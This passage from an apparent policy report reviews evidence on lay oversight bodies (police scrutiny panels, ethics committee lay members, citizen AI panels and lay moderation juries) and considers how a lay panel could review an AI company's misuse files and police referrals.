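A panel might seem unnecessary if outsiders could read all the records. New York State came closer to that in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, when it repealed section 50-a of its Civil Rights Law, which had kept police disciplinary records secret. Campaigners hoped officers would behave better once the public could look up their records.

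Nahra tested that hope in *This Is What Transparency Looks Like* (2025) with an interrupted time series, which uses the trend before a change to predict what would have happened without it and compares that prediction with what did happen. The study found that the repeal did not reduce the misconduct that civilians reported to the city's review board. But an analysis of newspaper articles found more coverage of police misconduct afterwards.

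The timing makes the result hard to interpret. The repeal became law within a week of its introduction, which suits the method, but that week fell during the pandemic and mass protests that led to over 2,000 allegations against 460 identified officers. If the repeal made officers slightly more careful, the protests could have hidden the effect. Most records also did not become public at once, so officers in the summer of 2020 had little reason to expect that their neighbours would soon read their files. Lawyers spent years in court to get many of the records, and ProPublica found that at least 88% of the disciplinary cases in the police department's online database had disappeared from it at some point, though some later returned.

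Nahra argues that openness can still help by informing the public, who may then demand stronger reforms. That seems right. Journalists and campaigners can use published records, while a panel can examine cases nobody has thought to ask about. Neither publication nor a panel is likely to change much if the organisation faces no consequences for what people find.

### Scrutiny panels in England and Wales

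The closest existing equivalent to a lay panel for AI misuse files may be the community scrutiny panels of England and Wales. Police officers there can search people in the street if they have reasonable grounds to suspect they are carrying something such as drugs or a weapon, and must normally record those grounds. Code A, the official code of practice on stop and search under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE), requires forces to arrange for community representatives to scrutinise these records, in consultation with the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force.

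Under Code A's notes, members of the public should concentrate on anonymised forms or statistics to protect the privacy of people searched, and forces should always include children and young people among those they consult. So the law already relies on ordinary people being able to usefully read anonymised records of decisions about suspects. A stop-and-search form is short, and the reader mainly has to decide whether a few sentences justify a search, which is far easier than judging a 5,000-word chat.

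Code A does not specify who should choose the records, how many a panel should read or what a force must do with the panel's opinions, and practice varies. In some forces police staff pick the cases, while in others panel members choose them or draw them at random. Many panels also watch body-camera video, which can show that an officer's written account left something out. Video is much harder to anonymise than a form because it captures faces, streets and voices, so a force that shows it has to rely more on vetting and promises of confidentiality.

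Feedback varies as much as selection. A panel's comments may go to the officer, to a supervisor or only into the minutes. Northamptonshire's Reasonable Grounds Panel has gone further than most. If its members find an officer's written grounds for a search inadequate, the officer gets feedback, and repeated failures can lead to retraining and a temporary loss of the power to search. Lay members can therefore affect individual officers, though they cannot decide criminal cases or dismiss anyone.

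Without such a link, a meeting can easily become a formality. Krishnamurthy cites a study of seven years of community meetings with the Chicago police, in which officers said nothing in response to residents' comments 74% of the time.

In *Stop and Search Powers: Are the police using them effectively and fairly?* (2013), the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that 27% of the 8,783 records it examined did not contain sufficient grounds for a search, and that fewer than half of forces were meeting the duty to let the public scrutinise the records. By its 2017 inspection, the share of records without reasonable grounds had fallen to 6%.

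The panels should not get all the credit for that. The inspectorate's criticism was embarrassing, the government launched a reform scheme in 2014, and forces cut the number of searches from about a million a year to about 300,000. Officers may also have learned to write better explanations for the same searches. An AI company's reviewers could likewise write tidier notes for a panel without making better decisions, so a panel needs to see some of the original conversation as well as the reviewer's reasons.

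The panels also have not resolved the main concern of many communities, that officers use their powers more often on some ethnic groups than others. In *Disproportionate use of police powers* (2021), the inspectorate reported that no force could satisfactorily explain this disparity. It also told forces to set up effective outside scrutiny of the use of force, and to tell panels what they had done in response to feedback. The Criminal Justice Alliance, a coalition of charities and campaign groups, had argued in *Stop & Scrutinise* (2019) that panels should be independent, well informed, representative and open to the public. In 2023 the Home Office published national guidance for panels, but forces do not have to follow it.

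Most of the British evidence comes from inspections and accounts of single forces, rather than from comparisons like Krishnamurthy's. It is good evidence that lay people can review the records, but much weaker evidence that their reviews change how officers treat people in later stops. A force could easily test whether reviews change conduct by sending the records of randomly chosen teams to its panel and comparing their later searches with those of the other teams.

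## Lay members of hospital and research ethics committees

The panels that review police searches in England and Wales consist mostly of local residents, whereas hospital and university ethics committees usually have one or two lay members among doctors and scientists. Researchers have studied these lay members since the 1980s and recorded some of their meetings, so there is good evidence on how lay people behave alongside professionals.

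Two different bodies are called ethics committees. A hospital ethics committee advises staff about individual patients, such as whether to tube-feed a woman with dementia who has stopped eating. It also trains staff and helps write hospital policy, and its advice is usually not binding. A research ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, reviews the plan for a study on people before the study begins and can refuse permission. An AI company's panel would resemble a hospital committee if it advised on whether to report a particular user to the police, and a research committee if it had to approve experiments in advance, such as giving an unreleased model access to the live internet.

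### From Seattle to the membership rules

In the early 1960s, a centre in Seattle could keep people with kidney failure alive by dialysis, but it had places for only a few of those who needed it. Doctors ruled out patients they considered medically unsuitable, and a committee of seven chose among the rest. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a labour leader, a state official and a surgeon.

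The argument for using lay people was that all the kidney patients still under consideration would benefit from treatment, so there was no medical basis for deciding who should live. But the members had no fixed criteria, and they considered income, marital status, dependants, education and churchgoing. After Life magazine described their work in 1962, critics objected that they favoured respectable people like themselves. Their task largely disappeared after 1972, when Congress extended public insurance to almost everyone with kidney failure. A lay panel judging flagged accounts could also favour people who seem respectable, by finding a polite and educated user less alarming than a crude one with the same plans.

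Later committees gave lay people a much smaller share of the seats. In 1972 the American public learned that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for 40 years to study the disease. Two years later Congress made review boards compulsory for federally funded research on people. *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (Klitzman, 2012) quotes the federal rules, which now require at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one who has no tie to the institution. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, decided that one person could fill both roles, so a board can meet the rules with a single outsider.

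An inquiry in New Zealand went further, recommending in 1988 that lay people make up half of each research ethics committee and chair it. The inquiry had investigated National Women's Hospital in Auckland, where a doctor had withheld standard treatment from women with early signs of cervical cancer. *Hospital/clinical ethics committees' notion* (Hajibabaee, Joolaee and colleagues, 2016) describes the inquiry's advice and the rules in other countries. In Croatia, for example, two of a committee's five members must come from outside medicine. The paper also reports that the share of US hospitals with ethics committees rose from 1% in 1983 to over 90% by 2001.

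### Who brings a case to a hospital committee

Many hospital staff don't know their hospital has an ethics committee. Grosek, Kučan and colleagues (2020), in *The first nationwide study on facing and solving ethical dilemmas*, surveyed 485 doctors, nurses and other staff in 14 Slovenian hospitals. About 70% often faced ethical dilemmas and 85% thought the committees' role was important, but only 51.4% knew their hospital had one. Of those who answered a further question, 36.5% knew staff could consult it. When they faced a dilemma, 94.2% said they talked to colleagues and 6.4% said they consulted the committee. About half of the people who received the questionnaire did not return it, and they may have known even less.

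*The Performance of the Ethics Committees in Teaching Hospitals* (Meraji, Sadoughi and colleagues, 2014) cites an Auckland study that found the same gap. In that study, 82% of doctors and 98% of nurses said an ethics advisory group played an important role, but 10% of the doctors and 6% of the nurses had used one.

Norway has some of the best records of what these committees do. Magelssen, Karlsen and Thoresen helped four municipalities set up committees for nursing homes, home care and similar services, and followed them for two and a half years (*Establishing Clinical Ethics Committees in Primary Care*, 2021). Each committee had seven to 13 members, including at least one doctor, one nurse and one lay member. Together the committees discussed 54 cases. The two busiest discussed 19 each, nearly eight a year, compared with an average of 4.7 a year for Norwegian hospital committees.

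Most of the cases concerned a decision that staff still had to make about a particular patient. The most common question was whether to override a patient's wishes, for example by moving a person with dementia into a nursing home against their will. Discussions lasted 81 minutes on average, and no panel could spend that long on each of the more than 200 police referrals that OpenAI made in a quarter.

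Magelssen and colleagues report who referred 40 of the 54 cases. Managers brought 18, staff who worked directly with patients brought 12, committee members seven and municipal office staff three. None of the 40 came from a patient or relative. Relatives attended ten discussions, and patients attended none. In several cases the committee suggested inviting the family, but the staff who had brought the case did not want them there.

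The lay member may also have missed some of the discussions. In 14 of the 50 discussions with records, only two to four committee members took part, and Magelssen and colleagues do not report which ones. They also never report what the lay members contributed, so the study is good evidence that such committees can work but doesn't show what a lay member adds to them.

A panel that waited for an AI company's staff to bring it cases would probably have the same trouble. Few employees would think to use it, managers would bring most of the cases, and the user would be absent. That is another reason to send every overruled recommendation to the panel automatically.

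### A randomised trial of ethics consultation

The best evidence that ethics advice changes decisions comes from a trial in the adult intensive care units of seven American hospitals, which Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003. It enrolled patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values, such as a family wanting to continue life support that the doctors thought futile. The researchers randomly assigned 278 patients to an ethics consultation and 273 to the usual care. A consultant reviewed the medical facts and the patient's known wishes with the doctors, nurses and family, and tried to help them agree.

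Death rates were the same with and without an ethics consultation, so consultation did not lead to more deaths. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those with a consultation spent less time on life support on average (Nanavaty, *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*).

| Patients who died before leaving hospital | Consultation | Usual care |
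|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| Days in intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Days of artificial feeding or fluids | 7.36 | 8.38 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in feeding could be due to chance. Most (87%) of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives involved found the consultations helpful.

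The researchers treated these shorter stays as a reduction in futile treatment. That judgement relies on hindsight, because nobody on the ward knew for certain who would die, although intensive care doctors can often tell when a patient is close to death.

The trial does not show whether lay members are useful, because it compared groups with and without a consultation and did not vary who gave it. The consultants drew on hospital policy, published ethical guidance, statutes and case law, which is specialist work. To test lay membership, researchers would have to randomly assign similar cases to committees with and without lay members and compare the advice.

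An AI company could still borrow the design. It could take the referrals that its staff disagree about and can safely delay, send a random half to a panel, and decide the rest as usual.

### What lay members talk about

On research committees, lay members mostly talk about the consent form, the document that tells volunteers what a study involves and what could go wrong. The survey *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* went to 28 non-scientists on the agency's boards, and nearly three-quarters of those who replied thought reviewing this form was their main duty. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies from around the world and found that lay members rely heavily on the scientists for an opinion on the rest of the study plan.

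Recordings of meetings support this. Lidz, Simon and colleagues taped 17 meetings at large American medical centres for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012). These boards assign each application to one or more reviewers, who read it closely and present it to the others. Community members, the boards' term for outsiders, were seldom the main reviewer and were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members in the same position.

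The community members spoke much more when they had no assigned role, usually about what the consent form told people. As reviewers, they were also more likely than others to raise confidentiality. That conflicts with a survey described by Klitzman, in which outside members were less likely than doctors or nurses to call protecting confidentiality very important. The recordings are better evidence because they show what members did rather than how they answered a survey.

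Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied meetings at eight leading American centres and found that assigned reviewers and chairs contributed substantially to the discussion, while the other members, lay or not, contributed little. A lay panel that divided its files among its members would probably follow the same pattern, so most decisions would rest on one or two readers. Lay readers might be more confident with a teenager's chat than with a drug trial, but they would probably be as hesitant as the community members with a log of what an AI agent did to a server.

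Lay members' focus on the consent form matters because doctors know the medical vocabulary and cannot easily read the form as a volunteer would. One chair told Klitzman that his board gives extra weight to community members' views and postpones a study if the form is unclear. Lay members on that board can therefore help delay a study until the researchers rewrite the form. But nearly all of the 46 people Klitzman interviewed ran the boards or were regular members, so his study mainly reports how professionals see their lay colleagues.

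Lay people can also judge risk and discomfort differently. Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated typical research procedures as riskier than federal regulations do. A patient on a guideline committee told researchers that when a doctor called a procedure "just a simple test", she described in graphic detail what it was like, and the doctor agreed with her.

### When professionals listen

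That patient took part in the most detailed study of lay members at work, *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection* (Biggane, Young and colleagues, 2022). One researcher interviewed 18 participants and spent about 230 hours observing 22 meetings and training sessions at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England. NICE's "lay members" are patients, carers and staff of patient charities, so many of them are better described as representatives of affected groups.

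Biggane and colleagues focused on the early step in which a committee decides which treatment results matter, such as survival, pain or side effects. The choice determines what evidence NICE's staff look for, and so affects everything that follows. Lay members rarely spoke at this stage. NICE's analysts arrived with a draft, and the discussion was full of technical terms. One patient said that half the time she had no idea what the others were talking about.

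Professionals sometimes excluded lay members openly. At a meeting on the care of newborn babies, a health professional said the committee should consider only clinically important results, which lay members "won't know about" and "don't care" about. The lay members sat in silence until the chair asked one of them, a carer, for her opinion. She suggested a result in everyday words, and another professional gave the clinical term for it.

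Similarly, the professionals in a cancer group could not agree whether to look for evidence on how patients manage their own condition. The chair asked a former patient, who rarely spoke uninvited, for his opinion. He was in favour, and after some questions the committee included the topic. His opinion counted because the experts were divided and the question was partly about what patients value.

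Biggane and colleagues found only four clear examples of lay influence on this step in their observations and interviews. In three of them, somebody had invited the lay member to speak. In the fourth, the lay member was a senior employee of a cancer charity who knew the subject thoroughly and needed no help. She told the researchers that an ordinary member of the public would have been lost.

The professionals on the newborn committee also had a more serious reason for discounting the lay members. A parent speaks for a baby but may want something other than what is best for it, and the doctors felt their duty was to the baby. An AI company's panel would face a similar problem if it included a victim's parent, who might reasonably want far more referrals than would be fair to other users.

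Lay members of American research boards meet the same mixture of goodwill and condescension. Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect* reports on Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo's interviews with 32 lay members of 11 boards. Of these members, 94% described good experiences with the scientists, but 88% had at some time met with disrespect or intimidation. One man, who had a background in research, asked the sensible question of whether two patients had suffered side effects because they had not taken a drug as instructed. He said the others looked at him as if he had "just landed from Krypton" and went on talking.

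*Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that the non-scientists on the NIH's boards said they contributed actively and were listened to, while lay members at academic medical centres felt unprepared and not respected. These are members' own impressions, and members who are listened to may still have no effect on a board's decisions.

### Whether training and greater numbers help

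Lay members want more training. Only seven of the 32 Sengupta and Lo interviewed had received a formal orientation, which could be as little as an hour's conversation. But the evidence that training changes what lay members do is weak. NICE runs sessions for its new lay members that explain the process and urge them to help choose which results matter. Members called the training helpful and empowering, but none of those Biggane and colleagues interviewed said it had affected their part in that choice, and most didn't remember that they were supposed to help choose.

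Biggane and colleagues warn against relying on training alone. Committees invite patients for their experience, so it makes little sense to train them into junior scientists. Biggane and colleagues also recommend training the professionals to use plain language and to understand why the lay view matters.

Training could not solve the problem of timing. One member needed about nine months to understand how her committee worked, and health professionals were often silent in early meetings too. By the time members were confident enough to ask for different evidence, the analysts said it was too late to change the search. A new AI panel would also make its most important choices first, such as which pools of files to sample, so it should be able to revisit them after about six months.

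Adding more lay members is a common proposal. Two American advisory bodies recommended that public members make up at least a quarter of each research board, according to the National Academies, and some of the people Sengupta and Lo interviewed wanted the same. Mark Rothstein, a bioethicist who surveyed American board members, disagrees. In Relias Media's *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations*, he argues that boards would gain more by recruiting nurses. All the nurses in his survey called it very important to tell volunteers about risks, compared with 86.8% of outside members and 86.6% of doctors. Outside members and doctors say they value this about equally, but the figures don't show who would notice that a particular form hides a risk.

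The argument is unsettled because very few studies measure how a committee's membership affects its decisions, a gap that Tumilty and colleagues treat as one of their main findings. The evidence that a good chair helps is slightly stronger. At NICE, lay members repeatedly changed something just after being invited to speak, but these were only a handful of episodes.

A clearer role may also help. Tumilty and colleagues describe a comparison between non-scientists on research boards and members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of a neighbourhood or patient group. The non-scientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their own community. Lay members of an AI panel would probably speak up more if they were asked to say how much risk justifies calling the police than if they were asked only to represent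 "the public". Another way to stop professionals dominating the discussion is to leave them out of it, as citizen panels do.

### Lay members with ties to the institution

Institutions usually recruit the members of the boards that review their research. Tumilty and colleagues report that recruitment is unsystematic and that some lay members are closely connected to the university or are retired doctors and scientists. The boards that Klitzman studied often found members by word of mouth. One "community member" used to run the same board's office and, when Klitzman interviewed her, managed the office of a research company whose studies the board reviewed. Another was a retired director of research.

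Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes his own appointment of this kind. He joined the board at Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, after talking with his doctor, who then headed it. He had been a research scientist for more than 50 years, including 25 on review boards as a scientist representative, and had once worked at Ochsner. He presents his scientific background as an advantage, and it probably makes him a more competent reviewer. But he is an outside expert with old ties to the institution, and the rules created his seat for someone with a different point of view.

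Habit, like appointment, can make lay members less independent. The lay members whom Sengupta and Lo interviewed had served for more than eight years on average, long enough to learn the work and perhaps to adopt their colleagues' assumptions. One chair told Klitzman approvingly that clergy on the board had praised its studies in church and helped to recruit volunteers. A member who promotes the research is no longer well placed to reject it. The equivalent at an AI company would be a panel member who toured schools to reassure parents about the company's safety work.

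Hospital committees can depend even more on the people they advise. Meraji and colleagues examined seven teaching hospitals in Mashhad, Iran, where the hospital's head picks several committee members. Two of the seven set no fixed term and replaced members at once when problems arose. The committees met between one and six times a year.

Requiring a lay member does not guarantee that one attends. Kudaibergenova and Jain (2026), in *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*, found no lay member in the records of 138 decisions, although the committee's own procedures required one. The records identify only about half of the panellists, but these include accountants, so people from outside medicine did sit on the committee.

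That committee approved 76 of the 138 studies at once and 59 on condition of changes, sent three back for reconsideration and rejected none. Refusals alone are a poor measure of a committee's independence, because it can also stop a bad study by insisting on changes. Still, the lack of refusals could be a sign of capture, since the committee belonged to an organisation under the health ministry. More worryingly, Kudaibergenova and Jain found that the letters often failed to mention serious ethical faults.

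### Full files and a duty of secrecy

Members of both kinds of committee, including lay members, see full confidential files and must keep them secret. A hospital committee may discuss a patient's diagnosis, family quarrels and last wishes. A research committee gets the whole application. In Kyrgyzstan, this includes the study plan, the consent form and the investigator's brochure, which sets out what is known about a drug. The reviewer's completed assessment is also confidential there. Because the files don't have to be redacted first, members avoid the over-redaction that a judge criticised in the ChatGPT copyright case.

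An AI company could use the same arrangement for some cases, letting a few members read a complete chat in a closed room. But the comparison has limits. A research committee usually reads a plan before any volunteer has signed up, so most of the secrets it keeps belong to scientists and drug companies. A hospital committee is trying to help the patient it discusses, whereas an AI panel's opinion might lead the police to visit the user. The 38 studies that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed cover members' expertise and participation, not leaks, so they don't show how well lay members keep secrets.

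Secrecy also stops the public from judging the committee. The Norwegian municipal committees wrote anonymised reports of all but one of their 54 discussions and published an account of their work every year. A lay panel could likewise read the full file in confidence and publish an anonymised version of its reasons. Removing identifying details from a few pages of reasons is much easier than removing them from a 5,000-word chat.

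## Citizen panels on AI, and whether non-experts can judge the cases

Professionals outnumber lay members on most ethics committees. A citizen panel consists entirely of members of the public, and professionals appear only as witnesses or facilitators. Campaigners and AI companies have both used this kind of exercise to ask people what they want from AI, but that doesn't test whether the same people could judge misuse files. The closest evidence on that question comes from experiments in which ordinary users decided what to do with abusive posts.

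### The UK People's Panel on AI

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety, and the AI Fringe, a week of public talks in London and elsewhere, ran alongside it. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, organised a People's Panel on AI to follow both events. Davies (2023) announced 12 members in *People's Panel on AI*, and 11 took part. Tennison and Davies write in *Let's give people power over AI* that the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lottery, chose the members to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, regions and familiarity with AI. The members included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

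The panel met over four days. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes 2 November, when members heard talks on AI and work, watched recordings of the summit's closing session and deliberated. On other days they questioned scientists and tried out AI tools. On the last day they presented seven recommendations, including a global governing body for AI, retraining for workers and a permanent role for citizens in AI policy.

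The seventh recommendation, on transparency, applies directly to incident records. Members suggested a tamper-proof record, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that stays private in normal times but that investigators can open when something goes wrong. They didn't need to understand servers to propose this, but they also didn't have to settle the hard questions of who would keep the record and who would decide when to open it.

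The organisers believe that members came to understand AI quickly. Most began the week afraid of it. They came to see it as a tool with limits, and became more hopeful, after learning, for instance, that ChatGPT could not tell them the day's weather because its training data stopped at an earlier date. But their hope is weak evidence that they understood AI. The sessions were part of an event whose partners included DeepMind, Accenture and Workday, according to the AI Fringe's later report, and a week of such talks might make anyone more hopeful. Connected by Data (2024) makes a narrower claim that is easier to accept, that members of the public soon understand what an algorithm could do to their lives, even though they may not understand how engineers code it.

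The panel depended heavily on other people's choices, including a programme that others had written. Its advisory group included Milltown Partners, the firm that ran the Fringe, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that paid for the independent evaluation of the panel. The evaluator was also helping the organisers "adjust as we go" during the week, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (2023). That probably improved the event, but it made the evaluator less independent. Two of the seven recommendations, to put citizens at the heart of decisions and to keep the panel going, match what Connected by Data campaigns for. Members may well have reached them unaided, but a panel organised by an industry body might have made different recommendations.

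There is little sign that the panel changed policy. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24* lists an invitation from techUK, the technology industry's trade association, for panel members to open its digital ethics conference, and a talk by one member at a conference on AI in schools, but it names no rule or decision that changed. The members kept meeting online every month, but the organisers had committed their time only until the end of March 2024 and were looking for sponsors, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024).

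Connected by Data later set up a People's Advisory Panel for a research programme on public attitudes. In the organisation's *Public Voices in AI*, the convener says the panel led to "tangible improvements" in the programme. That is the convener's own judgement, and a research team is easier to influence than a government.

A separate panel in Greater Manchester came closer to reviewing a company's work. *Peoples Panel for Artificial Intelligence* (Latham and Crockett, 2023) describes how nine residents questioned businesses and researchers about particular products. They took two days of training, which included a method for working out a product's possible consequences, and then held four sessions. But they heard about each product from people who wanted it to do well. A panel that hears only the company's presentation of a case has the same problem, however good its questions are.

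### When an AI company is the audience

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,000 Americans about how to make AI safe. Participants chose between pairs of statements and could add their own. OpenAI, which the project called a "committed audience", promised to attend a discussion and respond to the findings, but not to adopt any of them.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, including the five most popular, and the organisers wrote the other 92. One of those five asked for controls that could detect planned violence. Misuse ranked above every other specific risk, although people cared even more about who oversees AI. The paper therefore recommended that companies prove they enforce their usage policies, for example by publishing totals for misuse and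 for the action they took.

In its reply, printed in the same report, OpenAI agrees that the risk of people relying too much on AI needs better testing. The rest of the reply mostly lists work OpenAI was already doing and names no change it made because of the survey. OpenAI has since published some figures on enforcement, including its police referrals in 2026, but by then the Tumbler Ridge shooting had put it under much stronger pressure to do so.

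The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling" in AI at all. That was reasonable in a survey meant to produce ideas for safety tests, but it meant that nobody could vote for that answer. A company that wrote a lay panel's questions could exclude unwelcome answers in the same way, perhaps without noticing.

Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on possible rules for a chatbot or propose their own, according to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic then trained two models, one on a "constitution" built from the public's rules and one on the company's own constitution. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and did equally well on language and mathematics. Both were research models,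 but in March 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models and credited this experiment. It is only one principle, but it is the clearest evidence of influence from any of these exercises, because the company itself said where the change came from.

Meta held a community forum on generative AI in late 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, including whether they should use a person's past conversations. Their answers are hard to link to any particular change in Meta's products.

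The Stanford platform behind such events lets small groups talk by video without a human moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) cites a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by ordinary video chat with a moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. The platform could make panels that debate rules much cheaper, but it would help less with panels that review confidential files, which are safer in a closed room.

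In all three company exercises, people ranked, voted on or discussed general principles, without reading a misuse report or an incident file. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. They found that companies involved outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as value to customers and legal compliance. The 56 guidance documents they reviewed set out different aims, including a shift of power towards the people AI affects.

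### How often lay judges agree

In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) analysed how 863 registered users of AOL's comment sections would have moderated ten real comments, two each involving violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexually explicit language and doxxing (exposing someone's private details). A paid moderator had already approved five of the comments and blocked the other five.

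The users made the same choice as the paid moderators 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The users wanted to leave up 66% of the comments and the moderators approved half, so random decisions at those rates would match 50% of the time.

The users did not agree much with one another either. Barnoy's figures for the individual comments imply that two users picked at random would make the same choice about 60% of the time. Taking a vote would not have brought them closer to the paid moderators, because a majority would have left up nine of the ten comments and matched the moderators on only four.

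This does not prove that the users were bad judges, because the survey asked what should happen to each comment, not whether it broke a rule. In 35% of the decisions to leave a comment up, the user agreed that it was uncivil but didn't think it was bad enough to remove. That is a disagreement about where to set the threshold, which is a value judgement. The test was also small, and the users saw each comment without the conversation around it. OpenWeb, the company that moderates the comments, ran the survey.

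For each file, an AI company's panel should judge separately whether the decision followed the company's rule and whether the rule is right. If members say only what the company should have done, nobody can tell whether a disagreement comes from a staff mistake or from a rule the public dislikes.

The users also differed over labels. When they wanted a comment removed, their reason matched the comment's assigned category only 51% of the time. A panel that relabelled files to catch errors, as researchers did with police complaints in Philadelphia, would therefore raise many false alarms. It would need several readers for each file, and an expert to check those where all the readers disagreed with the company.

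Company decisions are open to dispute, so they aren't a fixed standard for judging lay people. In *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*, researchers compared a platform's legal decisions with their own reading of German law and found considerable differences. They concluded that the platform was removing legal posts and leaving illegal ones up. Volunteer moderators of online communities also disagree with one another. *Venire* (2024) presents software that identifies posts moderators are likely to disagree about and sends them to a panel. It was tested on cases from a Reddit debating forum. An AI company could use a similar system for flagged accounts, so that a lay panel would see close calls without relying on staff to share them.

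Discussion makes a group steadier, though not necessarily more accurate. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (2021), researchers changed people's pseudonyms so that the same group could meet again on a similar case without realising it. The groups were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the majority's initial view. A group with a different initial majority could be just as consistent in reaching the opposite decision. New York's police review board had this problem with its three-member panels.

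Who sits on the panel therefore matters a great deal. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a tool that predicts how a chosen mix of people would judge a post, and can show what mix would have reached the opposite verdict. When 18 forum moderators used it to pick 12-person juries, their juries were more diverse than the pool of people who had labelled the data, with nearly three times as many non-white jurors.

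Another difficulty is that people respond strongly to the words themselves. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed invented hateful posts to 2,622 Germans and Americans. The type and severity of the message affected their judgements more than its context did. Judging this way may suit a single post, but in a long chat with an AI system, a reader who reacts mainly to the most violent sentence could misjudge a teenager writing horror fiction or miss a calm user who keeps returning to the same plan.

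### What a briefing can do

An expert could teach the panel to look for such patterns, but a briefing can also shift verdicts without improving them. In 2015 Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson tested instructions that New Jersey's courts wrote to teach jurors why eyewitnesses make mistakes. Mock jurors who heard the instructions became less likely to convict whether the eyewitness evidence was weak or strong, so they were more sceptical but no better at telling good evidence from bad.

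A lay panel could react in the same way, even if everything its members heard was true. If a threat assessor began by describing the warning signs people missed before past attacks, members might want more referrals of every kind. If a civil liberties lawyer began with police raids on innocent people, they might want fewer.

The panel can check for this by having each member write down a verdict on each file before and after the briefing. If the briefing is useful, members should change their minds about some files and not others. If they all move in one direction on every file, the speaker has probably changed the members' general mood. The test works best if the batch includes a few files that outside specialists agree are clearly harmless or clearly dangerous. The panel should also choose some of the speakers itself, as DeepMind's reviewers did when they hired their own experts.

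### Whom the public wants to decide

Even a panel that judges well may not persuade the public. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users real posts, each with an invented decision to remove it or leave it up. They told participants that the decision came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated the expert panels as more legitimate than the juries or the algorithm. The ratings for contractors fell in between and did not differ clearly from the others. Pan and colleagues had expected the juries to be rated highest, but many participants worried that jurors would impose their own opinions or that nobody had vetted them.

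People's ratings depended far more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it. Agreement could move a rating by about 7.4 points on a 20-point range, while the gap between experts and juries was 1.7 points.

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to imagine that they disagreed with a decision about whether a post was harmfully misleading, and then to rate different groups that might make that decision. The table gives some of the average ratings on a seven-point scale, several of them calculated from the study's estimates.

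| Who decides | Rating |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject, who discuss the post | 4.3 |
| Thirty people representing the nation, who pass a knowledge test and discuss the post | 4.2 |
| Three experts in the subject, without discussion | 4.2 |
| Three people, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three people representing the nation | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
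| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

People trusted decisions by the head of a social media company no more than a coin flip. They trusted small lay juries more than that but less than experts, which is some support for Meta's choice of an expert board. A larger jury, a knowledge test and discussion each narrowed the gap, but going from 30 members to 3,000 did not increase trust further. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the experts and Democrats rated them below, so neither kind of panel would satisfy everyone.

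These ratings concern misleading posts on social media, and they measure acceptance, not accuracy. Producing them would also take a panel a lot of time if the files were long. If 30 members each read the same 300 chats of 5,000 words, they would spend about 3,000 hours in total. The panel would save time if all 30 members debated the company's rules using a handful of example files, and groups of three or four read the rest.

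### The strain of reading abusive material

Reading violent and abusive material all day can make people ill. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. A panel member would read much less, perhaps ten hours a quarter, but would have less training and might have volunteered without knowing what the files contain.

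The experiments with lay judges provide little evidence about the risk of distress from reading disturbing material, because their participants read so briefly. Participants in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) received mental health resources and a warning that they would see violent content, but half of them finished in 7.4 minutes or less. That is far less exposure than reading the conversations of someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter would involve. Members of the People's Panel found its four days exhausting even though they read nothing of the kind, and one recalled waking at 3am to write down questions.

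Some precautions are easy to take. Staff can put a warning on each file, members can refuse a file without giving a reason, and the company can pay for independent counselling. Shorter sessions would also help but would lengthen the queue.

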